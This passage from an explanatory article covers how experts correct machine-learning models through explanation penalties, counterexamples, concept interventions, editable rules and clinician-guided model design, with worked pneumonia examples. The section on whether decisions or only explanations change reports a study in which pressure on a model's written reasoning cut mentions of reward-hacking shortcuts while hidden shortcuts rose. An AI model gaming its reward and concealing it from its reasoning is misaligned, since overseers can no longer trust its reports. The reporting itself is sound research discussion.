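- λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that the developers choose to set the strength of the second and third terms.

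The first term is small when the model gives high probabilities to the right diagnoses. The second grows when the model's output is sensitive to features the expert marked as irrelevant. The third penalizes large parameters, and many ordinary models include it.

Suppose a model has two features, haze in the lung (x₁) and the corner label (x₂), each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model computes a score of 1.2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, so a film with both features scores 2.2. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into a pneumonia probability of 0.9. The radiologist marks the corner label as irrelevant, so *A* is 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₁.

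With two possible diagnoses, the sum inside the penalty is log p + log(1 − p). As x₂ increases, log p rises at a rate of 2 × (1 − p), and log(1 − p) falls at a rate of 2 × p. Together they give:

gradient = 2 × (1 − 0.9) − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6

penalty = (−1.6)² = 2.56

The developers then multiply the penalty by λ₁. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms have similar sizes. The first term here is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so λ₁ would be about 0.04 if this were the only film.

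Training can reduce the penalty by moving weight from the corner label to the haze, which is the change the radiologist wants. If the corner label's weight drops to 0.5 and the probability stays at 0.9, the gradient shrinks to −0.4 and the penalty to 0.16.

Training can also reduce the penalty by making the model less certain. For any weight *w*, the gradient is *w* × (1 − 2p), so when p is 0.5 the penalty is zero, however large the corner label's weight. For example, a film with a score of 0 has a probability of 0.5. If its corner label has a weight of 2, removing the label would lower the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12, yet the penalty for relying on the label is zero.

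The first term limits this problem because it rises when the model is unsure about films with a known diagnosis. However, an interactive loop tends to select films with probabilities near 0.5, and the penalty does almost nothing for these films until training moves their probabilities away from 0.5. To avoid this, developers could instead penalize the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)), which in a logistic model always equals the weight.

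### The sugar-beet experiment

Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to plant disease detection. They placed discs of sugar-beet leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. Some discs came from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. A neural network separated infected from healthy leaves with a balanced accuracy of 99%. This seemed suspicious because only about half the infected samples had visible symptoms.

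Saliency maps showed that the network recognised infected samples largely by the agar, a spurious cue that reflected light differently under infected leaves. A plant physiologist studied the maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers then marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network, applying the penalty for relying on those areas to one of its internal layers instead of the raw pixels. A real expert supplied one general rule, but the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction by applying her rule to every image.

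To find out whether the network still needed the agar, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with uniform values:

| Background of the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With the last kind of background, the original network did no better than guessing, and the correction raised accuracy by 32 percentage points. On unchanged images, the correction reduced accuracy by four points because the agar did help predict infection there. A hospital should expect a similar loss when it tests its corrected model on the usual films, and the benefit may appear only on films where the corner label no longer matches the diagnosis.

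The penalty worked less well on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87% after correction, and the network still used the background at every setting the researchers tried. Ordinary photographs contain less information about the leaf, so the network may have had too little else to use.

### Generating counterexamples for the expert to judge

An expert can outline a spurious cue such as a scar or a patch of agar, but not one such as size. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from toxicity tests that count follicles in rat ovaries. A growing follicle differs from an earlier one in its layers of cells, but it is usually also larger, so a model can classify most follicles by size. A saliency map would highlight the follicle whether the model used its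 cell layers or its size.

Their method shows the expert a counterfactual image instead. A generative model alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer, and the expert judges whether the feature that matters has changed. For the pneumonia model, the program might change the classifier's answer from "pneumonia" to "normal" by erasing only the corner label. The radiologist would reject that change because the altered film would still show pneumonia. The program would then add the film to the training data, labeled as pneumonia, and retrain the model. She would not have to draw anything or know in advance which cue to look for.

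Bender and colleagues tested this on five tasks. The follicle task used a dataset of 1,507 images, and the other four each used 1,000 training images. They measured accuracy for each of the two classes with and without the cue, then averaged the four results so that a model could not score well by using the cue alone.

| Task | Spurious cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
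| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Whether the person is male or female | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital that prepared the sample | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Growing follicles | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Most of these judgements came from an "oracle", a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation, so the table shows what nearly ideal feedback could achieve. A hospital that already had such a model would have little reason to correct the first one.

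The researchers compared the oracle with a human teacher only on the squares task. After one round, both had improved the classifier, the oracle more than the human. A program that accepted or rejected images at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the improvement must have come from the judgements and not simply from having more images. But judging the brightness of a square takes no expertise, so the comparison is weak evidence of how radiologists would perform as teachers.

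The method also depends on the image generator. With three other generators, accuracy on the cancer task stayed at 55.3% or fell to about 50%. If a generator makes unrealistic films or never alters the corner label, the radiologist cannot correct the model's reliance on that label.

### When the penalty does not help

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, found that the gradient penalty rarely beat ordinary training. In one experiment, they trained models on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. They then tested the models on plain triangles and circles, which a model could classify only if it had learned to use head shape. The table gives the average accuracy of 30 models trained on equal numbers of foxes and cats.

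| Training drawings | No explanations | Gradient penalty | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

Tao and Shokri give two reasons for the penalty's poor results. The gradient may be a bad measure of what the model uses, so reducing it may not necessarily change the model's decisions. The two main terms of the loss can also pull the parameters in opposite directions, which slows training or leaves the model with a poor compromise.

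Their own method alternates between the two aims. It first trains the whole model on the right answers. Then it shows the model only the region that explains the answer, such as the outline of the head, and adjusts one added layer so that the full image produces similar internal features. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 drawings when one class was nine times as common as the other, and all three methods scored 82% or 83%. The datasets already included the explanations, so no expert corrected a model during training.

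These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. The clothing and sugar-beet images each had one strong spurious cue, and the corrections marked where it was. A model trained on a few dozen drawings could learn many different wrong rules, so forbidding some of them did not lead it to the right one. Tao and Shokri argue that experts can point out the right reason more easily than list all the wrong ones.

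They also point out that when developers know about a spurious cue, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective than penalizing the model for using it. The hospital could black out the corners of all its films before training, but not scars, which appear in different places and may cover lung tissue that the model needs.

### Corrections to language models

Retraining a large language model after every correction would be slow, and the change would be hard to undo. Some systems store corrections outside the model instead. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for a table of 159 records of cancer trials. Clinicians may ask for facts that the table implies but doesn't state, such as which protein a drug targets.

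When an expert corrects such answers, the language model writes a short program that reproduces the corrected values. If there are at least six different values, the system holds back 30% of them to test the program. The system accepts the program only if it reproduces at least 90% of the values in both groups. It can reuse the program for later questions of the same kind, and experts can read or delete it.

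The researchers simulated corrections to 299 questions by supplying the reference answers. The system created 24 programs from these corrections. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 score, which combines the share of returned values that were correct with the share of correct values returned, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. In another test, which used corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs' rules also worked on new trials.

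The improvement was uneven. Scores for questions about dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, but 20 of the 31 types of question changed by less than one percentage point. The score for 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which inhibit blood vessel growth, fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule from a similar type of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that experts must approve each new rule. No clinician used the system, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would notice a bad rule before approving it.

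Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected judgements from real experts, but on a different kind of explanation. Their system examines features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that are each supposed to represent one concept. Other language models write and score descriptions of these features. Three interpretability researchers looked for faulty descriptions and faulty features among 16,384 features of Google's Gemma-2-9b. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions seemed accurate until an expert compared the two features.

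Each expert spent about two hours making 138 to 168 judgements, and a classifier then used these to label the remaining features. Kim and colleagues compared the results with 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. The experts' own labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Overall, each expert's session scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely better than the 0.36 of a fully automatic method. Pooling the three experts raised the score to 0.62, mainly because their own labels replaced many of the classifier's.

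The comparison used features that the system often selected because they were ambiguous, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones. Still, a hospital should be cautious about software that applies one radiologist's corrections to thousands of similar films. The hospital could first ask her to check a random sample of the films the software has marked.

All three experts attributed most failures to features with no coherent pattern rather than to bad descriptions of good features. A better description would not fix such a feature. The experts identified these faults in their labels, but nobody used the labels to change the language model.

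### Whether the decisions change or only the explanations

Retraining can improve a model's explanations without much changing how it makes decisions. If every heatmap from the pneumonia model falls on the lungs after retraining, the model may have stopped using the corner label, or it may still use the label in a way that the heatmap no longer shows.

The sugar-beet results show signs of this problem. The corrected network's saliency maps highlighted only leaf tissue, but replacing the background still lowered accuracy from 95% to 87% with one kind of replacement and to 82% with the other. If the network had ignored the background, accuracy would not have changed. The correction had greatly reduced the network's dependence on the background, but the maps did not show the dependence that remained.

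Google found a stronger example in a language model that writes out its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on that model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Google analysed one small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, language associated with shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

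Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any production model, and no expert was correcting explanations. Pressure on written reasoning also differs from a penalty on gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity directly. But in both cases, training can reward a better-looking explanation while the shortcut still improves the score.

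Counterexamples are less vulnerable to this problem because they make the shortcut less useful. Once the training data contain many pneumonia films without corner labels and many healthy films with them, the label no longer predicts the diagnosis. A gradient penalty leaves that association in the data, so the model can still improve its predictions by using the label in any way the penalty doesn't measure.

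An expert who watches the explanations improve may not suspect that anything is wrong. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions in which a simulated AI made the same predictions each time. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the AI had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the right rule and 12% when they did not. In a larger version with 106 people, Schramowski and colleagues found that wrong explanations reduced trust even when the predictions were right. Participants in these studies only watched and did not correct anything, but their answers suggest that people judge what a model has learned largely by its explanations.

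The hospital therefore needs to test the decisions separately. It could paste the corner label onto 200 films of healthy lungs and count how many answers change to "pneumonia", both before and after retraining. If the count falls from 60 to 5, the correction has worked. If it falls only to 55, the model has learned little except to produce a different heatmap. Tao and Shokri likewise tested their models on plain triangles and circles instead of inspecting saliency maps.

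If retraining fails this test, the radiologists' judgements can still be useful. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) used judgements of explanations to train a second program, REX, which withholds a prediction when its explanation is likely to be poor. REX bases this decision on the explanation and on automatic measures of its faithfulness and stability. On five datasets with simulated judgements, REX ranked a good explanation above a bad one between 67% and 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking by the model's confidence was much less reliable. On a dataset about sleep, it placed the good explanation higher only 24% of the time, so the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

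Stradiotti and colleagues also collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations, five for each, and REX outperformed the alternatives on these as well. For the pneumonia model, a program like REX could hold back answers whose heatmaps fall on the corner of the film and leave those patients to the radiologist. It would not help if the model had already been trained to produce heatmaps that avoid the corner, so the hospital would have to train the program on explanations from before the failed correction.

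## Letting experts edit the model's concepts and rules

Corrections to explanations change a model only through retraining. Developers can instead build the model out of findings and rules that the radiologist can read. If she disagrees with one, she can correct a finding for one patient or rewrite a rule that applies to all patients, and see the effect immediately.

### Correcting a concept for one patient

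A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first uses the X-ray to give each concept a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The second computes the diagnosis from those values alone. If a person changes a value, which researchers call an intervention, the model recomputes the diagnosis.

Suppose the pneumonia model has two concepts, haze in the lung (*a*) and a blurred heart border (*b*), and computes:

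probability of pneumonia = sigmoid(2*a* + *b* − 1.5)

For one film, the model gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9. The score is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.2, which the sigmoid (logistic function) converts to a probability of 0.45, so the model outputs "no pneumonia". The radiologist sees haze behind the heart that the model has missed, and sets *a* to 1. This raises the score to 2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.4 and the probability to 0.80, so the output changes to "pneumonia".

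Her intervention changes this decision but not the model. The developers could save her corrections and use them later to retrain the part that detects haze. Even then, the weights of 2 and 1 would stay the same, so correcting *a* won't fix the problem if the model gives haze too little weight.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older design for modern neural networks and tested how correcting a model's concepts affects its predictions. One of their models graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. To simulate an expert's corrections, a program replaced the model's concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the concept models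 did about as well as an ordinary network on this task. On a second task, identifying 200 species of birds, the best concept model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The effect of an intervention depends on how the developers trained the model. They can train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from true concept values. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped these models most, although on the X-rays they did slightly worse than the others when nobody intervened. Developers can also train both parts together. If they put too little emphasis on the concepts, the value labelled "haze" may carry other information that helps the diagnosis. In one such model, replacing the concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Before choosing a training method, a hospital therefore needs to know whether its radiologists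 will make corrections.

Concepts can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network was wrong on 62.7% of the test images, and the concept models on 48% to 50%. Birds of many species have black wings, so the concept "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds and the model could not rely on any one of them to detect it. A concept model might still rely on the hospital's corner label. If most films with haze also carry the label, the model could learn to detect "haze" partly from the label, and the concept would look sensible to the radiologist despite its unreliable basis.

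### When people make the corrections

Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic, partly because the simulated expert never misjudged a concept. They said that only studies with people could show whether a radiologist working with a concept model would outperform either alone.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies. In one, 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise each classified ten skin images as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model showed its answer alongside concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider the clinician could move. In the other study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts, such as the total in the player's hand, described the cards, and 52 of the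 players had sliders.

Many people never touched the sliders. Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 interventions between them, and 23 of the 52 players made 243.

Players agreed with the model more often when they intervened, on 86.7% of moves compared with 77.1% when they did not. Some of this increase probably arose because Furby and colleagues counted a move as agreement if it matched the model's answer either before or after the sliders moved, which gave players who intervened more chances to match. When players intervened, they agreed with the model's original answer on 76.7% of moves, almost the same rate as when they did not intervene. Clinicians showed no such increase, agreeing with the model on 78.1% of images when they intervened and 81.8% when they did not. When they intervened, they agreed with its original answer only 65.6% of the time, so they seem to have used the sliders mainly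 when they doubted the model.

Intervening did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. Clinicians who intervened were right on 78.6% of images, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With so few clinicians, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Every clinician also had the model's help, so the study can't show how well they would have done alone.

The difference from the simulations has at least two likely causes. First, people often moved the sliders to explore the model, whereas the simulated expert only corrected it. Furby and colleagues classified about half of the clinicians' interventions and two-thirds of the players' as adjustments, in which someone moved a slider only part of the way or changed the same concept several times. Second, the models and the people seem to have weighted the concepts differently. Interventions mostly made the concept values more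 accurate, but only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changed the model's answer. Similarly, in the pneumonia example, if the radiologist raises *b* from 0.9 to 1, the probability rises only from 0.45 to 0.48, however important she considers a blurred heart border.

A larger experiment found a benefit on one task but not the other. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) had 705 online participants after exclusions. About half judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the rest told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. They saw either no AI, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts they could change.

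| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On average, letting people edit the concepts added almost nothing to showing them. But about a third of people who could edit them never did (36% for emails and 35% for sparrows). On sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

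The sparrow result may overstate the benefit of intervening, because participants chose when to do it. They may have changed concepts mainly on the photographs they found easiest, or those who intervened may have been more careful people. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation is the whole explanation, since people who used the controls on emails did no better than the rest. They suggest that intervening helps when people find the task difficult but can easily see whether a concept is present. A striped chest is visible in a photograph, but whether an email conveys "time pressure" is a matter of opinion. Even on sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the wrong concept values, compared with 22% on emails.

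For the pneumonia model, the hospital could have two radiologists label the same films independently and keep only the concepts they usually agree on. It should also count how many of the model's concept errors the radiologists correct.

### Rewriting the rules

A radiologist who thinks the model gives haze too little weight has to change the formula. If she raises the weight of *a* from 2 to 3, the film with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9 goes from 0.45 to 0.50, and every other film with some haze also gets a higher probability. Users of EluciDebug, the email sorter, edited word weights this way. Because one change affects all future decisions, this kind of correction is powerful, but a mistaken change is also more harmful.

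In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) first watched how people edit rules with little help. They gave 14 university students a simple editor for decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests. The students wrote rules to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease, starting from a guideline rule the researchers supplied. An indicator showed how accurate their rules were.

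Most students preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, although the guideline rules were more accurate. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The students found repeated editing tedious and often could not reach satisfactory accuracy. They also struggled to choose cut-offs, such as the blood pressure at which a patient counts as high risk, and wanted suggestions that would improve their rules without replacing them.

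The system that Chen and colleagues then built, CoExplain, has three functions:

1. **Reading.** The underlying model is a neural network. CoExplain trains a decision tree to imitate the network's answers and shows the user the tree. In the later experiment, the trees gave the same answer as the networks in about 97% of cases.
2. **Writing.** The user edits the tree or draws a new one, and CoExplain converts it into a neural network with the same logic.
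3. **Enhancing.** CoExplain trains that network on data, turns the result back into a tree, and displays it next to the user's version. The user can accept all of the changes, some of them or none.

The conversion in the second step works because simple arithmetic can imitate logic. Take the rule "if the temperature is at least 38°C and the breathing rate is at least 24, then pneumonia". One unit of the network outputs *p*, which is close to 1 when the temperature is well above 38 and close to 0 when it is well below. Another outputs *q* for the breathing rate. A third unit combines them:

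*p* AND *q* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

If both tests are true, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and if only one is true, the result is 0. A patient slightly above both cut-offs might have *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, which gives 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. When several branches of the tree lead to the same diagnosis, the network adds their results and caps the total at 1, which imitates "or".

The tree's yes-or-no tests have now become gradual, so training can improve them in small steps. The cut-off of 38°C is a single number in the network. In the cautious form of enhancement, training can change only such numbers, perhaps moving 38 to 37.8, and the user can lock any cut-off she wants to keep. The bolder form can also add, remove and rearrange tests. To limit how far it goes, CoExplain trains the network to reduce a sum of three terms:

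Loss = L(data) + λ₁ × L(behaviour) + λ₂ × L(structure)

L(data) grows when the network's answers differ from the correct ones. L(behaviour) grows when the new tree's answers differ from those of the user's tree. L(structure) grows with the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. The higher she sets them, the closer the new tree stays to her own and the less freedom the program has to fit the data.

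Chen and colleagues compared CoExplain with two simpler versions in an experiment with 43 university students. Fifteen could only read the AI's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain. To make the AI disagree with the guideline rules given to participants, the researchers trained it on one part of each dataset and derived the guidelines from another. Participants then predicted the AI's answers to new cases, first without looking at its rules.

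| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers predicted, incomes | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| AI's answers predicted, house prices | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| AI's answers predicted, heart disease | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| AI's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes separating the AI's rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
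| Edits made | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time | none | 7.18 min | 3.36 min |

People who could edit the rules predicted the AI far better than people who could only read them, and CoExplain roughly halved the time editors needed. But editors were predicting rules they had largely written themselves, while readers were predicting a model trained on data that conflicted with their guideline. This shows that people understand rules they have written, but is weaker evidence that editing helps them understand a model someone else has built. Chen and colleagues also appear to have reused the 14 people from their first study as the group that edited by hand, which would weaken the comparison further.

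Editing by hand reduced the AI's accuracy on its original data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain recovered about half of that loss. Despite the remaining loss, radiologists' rules could improve the model if the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. If the patients are similar, the rules make the model worse.

Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. Some had good reason to, including a pharmacy student who didn't know the normal range for a maximum heart rate. Another participant gave in after the program repeatedly dropped age from the rules, and decided to "just follow the AI and see". The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether participants were learning sensibly from the data or relying too much on the AI. None of them took part as subject experts, and a cardiologist might accept fewer changes to a rule about heart disease.

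Chen and colleagues also estimated how many labels would have the same effect as the edits. On the heart disease task, retraining the network took 148 labels to match CoExplain on the guideline data, or about 16 minutes of labelling at 6.6 seconds per label. A program supplied these labels, and a doctor would need far longer than 6.6 seconds to diagnose heart disease, so editing a rule may save even more time than this estimate suggests.

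### Building a model from clinicians' objections

In the work described so far, someone had already chosen the concepts. With written medical notes, choosing them is a large part of the work, because a topic such as smoking can become many different questions, such as whether the patient smokes now, used to smoke, or is trying to stop. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system that divides this work between an AI agent and a team of clinicians and data scientists.

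The agent is a large language model that follows a fixed procedure. It extracts key phrases from each patient's notes, and a statistical program finds the phrases most closely associated with the outcome. The agent turns these phrases into candidate concepts, which are yes-or-no questions such as "Does the note mention the patient having altered mental status?" It answers each question for every patient, tries each candidate in place of an existing concept, and keeps the swap if predictions improve. The final model is a short list of questions with a weight for each, so a clinician can use it at the bedside without AI.

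The team then reviews the list, the agent's answers and the patients for whom the model was wrong. The team can rewrite the agent's instructions, change which patients are in the data, or alter how the program selects and weighs concepts. The agent then runs again. Each review took the teams one to two hours.

Feng and colleagues first used HACHI to predict which children with head injuries would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. Doctors need to know which children should have a CT scan, since a missed injury is dangerous but the radiation can cause cancer. The team had one children's emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. Their data came from the emergency departments at two campuses of a California children's hospital, Oakland and Mission Bay, and initially included 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without. They decided on a model with five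 concepts.

They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen injured child above a randomly chosen uninjured one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Round | AUC | What the team objected to | What it changed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" gave away existing diagnoses, and another concept described how staff wrote notes | Removed patients with earlier CT results and made every question ask about the patient |
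| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each concept's direction to match clinical expectations |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The team stopped here, with 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.90 was an improvement because the first score was inflated. The model is supposed to help doctors decide whether to order a CT scan, which is how they usually learn of a brain bleed. But the team found that many children had come from other emergency departments with a diagnosis already in their notes, and the model was using it. Doctors would need the model's help with newly injured children, who would have no such diagnosis. Removing the already diagnosed patients left 304 of the 400 injured children, so the two scores also come from different groups,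 and a difference of 0.02 means little.

The other faulty concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. A mention of the scale is a spurious cue, like the label in the corner of the X-ray, because staff may be more likely to record the score when they are already worried about a child. The team could spot this without a saliency map because the model consisted of five readable questions.

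In the second round, the model counted a normal coma score in a child aged two or over as evidence of a brain injury, which makes no clinical sense. The data scientists proposed a general rule that the program would accept a concept only if its weight had the expected sign, positive for a danger and negative for a reassuring finding. The language model supplied the expected signs, so the clinician didn't have to specify each one, but someone would still need to check them.

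When the team compared the campuses, it found a problem with the third round's model, which had seemed finished. The model's strongest concept, loss of consciousness, separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more serious cases, and it had supplied three times as many patients. Giving the campuses equal weight raised the AUC at Mission Bay from 0.71 to 0.80 and left Oakland's at 0.93. The overall AUC rose by only 0.01, so a team looking only at that score would have missed most of the benefit. The Mission Bay figures are less certain because they are based on fewer children.

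The final concepts are loss of consciousness (weight 1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and a normal walk (−0.22). In this kind of model, a weight of 1.58 multiplies the odds of a brain injury by e^1.58, or almost five. Head trauma multiplies them by only 1.08 and appears in the notes for 95% of the children, so one of the model's five concepts adds little to its predictions. A further round could have replaced it.

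Feng and colleagues compared the result with PECARN, the most widely used rule for deciding which children need a scan. On the same notes, PECARN had an AUC of 0.75, and a model built from an unrevised, brainstormed list of risk factors had an AUC of 0.88. They also set each model to detect about 90% of the injured children and measured its specificity, the share of uninjured children it correctly cleared. Specificity rose in every round, from 48% to 62%, 75% and finally 81%, compared with 56% for PECARN and 64% for the brainstormed list. These figures are imprecise, with a range of uncertainty from 55% to 88% for the final model. The comparison also puts PECARN at a disadvantage, since its designers wanted it to miss almost no injuries. Few emergency departments would accept a model that detects only 90% of injured children and so misses one in ten.

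### A second HACHI model and the missing control group

The second task was to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of general surgery. An anaesthesiologist joined the team for this task. The team used preoperative notes from 800 patients who developed the condition and 800 who didn't, chose a model with ten concepts, and ran three rounds.

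The first model had an AUC of 0.60. The team noticed that it used only the patients' characteristics, although the type of operation often matters more. After the team told the agent to consider surgical risks as well, the AUC rose to 0.70. The team then objected that concepts such as "high-risk surgery" were so vague that two clinicians might answer differently for the same patient. In the third round, each question had to include a definition or example, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres, and the AUC reached 0.73. On patients from the following months, the three models had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the last revision made the questions clearer but did not improve predictions for later patients.

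An existing risk score for general surgery reached 0.64 to 0.66 on the first set of patients, and a model built from 30 brainstormed concepts reached 0.70. Both scored 0.67 on the later patients, well below HACHI's final model.

In the last round, the anaesthesiologist also suspected that the medicines patients took at home would help predict kidney injury. The agent searched for such concepts, but none of the final ten is mainly about medicines. HACHI tests an expert's idea against the data before using it, whereas CoExplain puts a user's rule straight into the model. The test protects HACHI from a clinician's mistaken hunches, but it could also discard a correct idea about something too rare to show up in 1,600 patients.

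These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians, because Feng and colleagues did not run the later rounds without them. The brainstormed lists are only a partial substitute for that comparison, because they came largely from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, and nobody revised them. Running the agent for longer would probably not have been enough, since extra iterations did not significantly improve its models. But data scientists working alone might have noticed the gap between the campuses, and a second language model might have flagged "brain bleed" if asked to look for leaked diagnoses. A proper comparison would run two teams for the same number of rounds, only one of them with a clinician.

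Two other features of the study make the improvement look larger. In the default instructions for kidney injury, the researchers had told the agent to focus on patient characteristics, so part of the jump from 0.60 to 0.70 came from removing their own restriction. The teams also saw each model's score on the test patients before deciding what to change, which over several rounds can tailor a model to those patients. The kidney model's good results on later patients are reassuring, but the brain-injury model had no such test.

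### Asking clinicians for rules or for preferences

Experts can easily say whether a factor should raise or lower a risk, and the sign rule in the brain-injury project used this knowledge. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on its own in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their model predicted whether a patient would survive for ten years after treatment. For some features, its predictions moved in the wrong direction. For example, a more advanced tumour could raise a patient's predicted chance of survival.

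They surveyed five clinicians about how each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They used the answers and a discussion with one of the clinicians to identify nine features that should only lower survival, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses. They then trained a second model that had to obey these constraints. Both models had an AUC of 0.77. The constraints improved performance when the training set had only 100 or 200 patients and made no difference with larger ones. When the researchers deliberately reversed the constraints, performance fell at every training set size, so the model could not have followed just any rule without performing worse.

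Making the model behave sensibly therefore did not reduce its accuracy, but the researchers would never have found the problem by measuring accuracy. Many models can fit the same data equally well, and the clinicians' knowledge gave the researchers a reason to choose one of them.

Vallon and colleagues also tried to obtain this knowledge with a method modelled on chatbot training, in which people choose the better of two answers. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For every patient, they saw two bar charts of feature attributions, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and chose the chart that showed the better prediction. They did not know how the models differed.

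The clinicians chose the constrained model for 47.7% of the 216 patients (uncertainty range 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two charts differed more (p = 0.031), and the researchers take this as early evidence that such comparisons could one day help train prediction models. That may be possible if developers select only the patients for whom the models differ most. It looks weak as a general method, because training on all 216 choices would not have favored the model that follows the clinicians' own rules.

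The charts probably made the task harder than it needed to be, because each showed just the five most important features for one patient. A clinician could see that the tumour's stage lowered this man's predicted survival, but not that a more advanced stage would have raised it again. Seeing that would require a graph of predicted survival at every stage, with everything else unchanged. Vallon and colleagues drew such graphs to find the model's faults, and clinicians might have chosen better if they had seen the graphs too.

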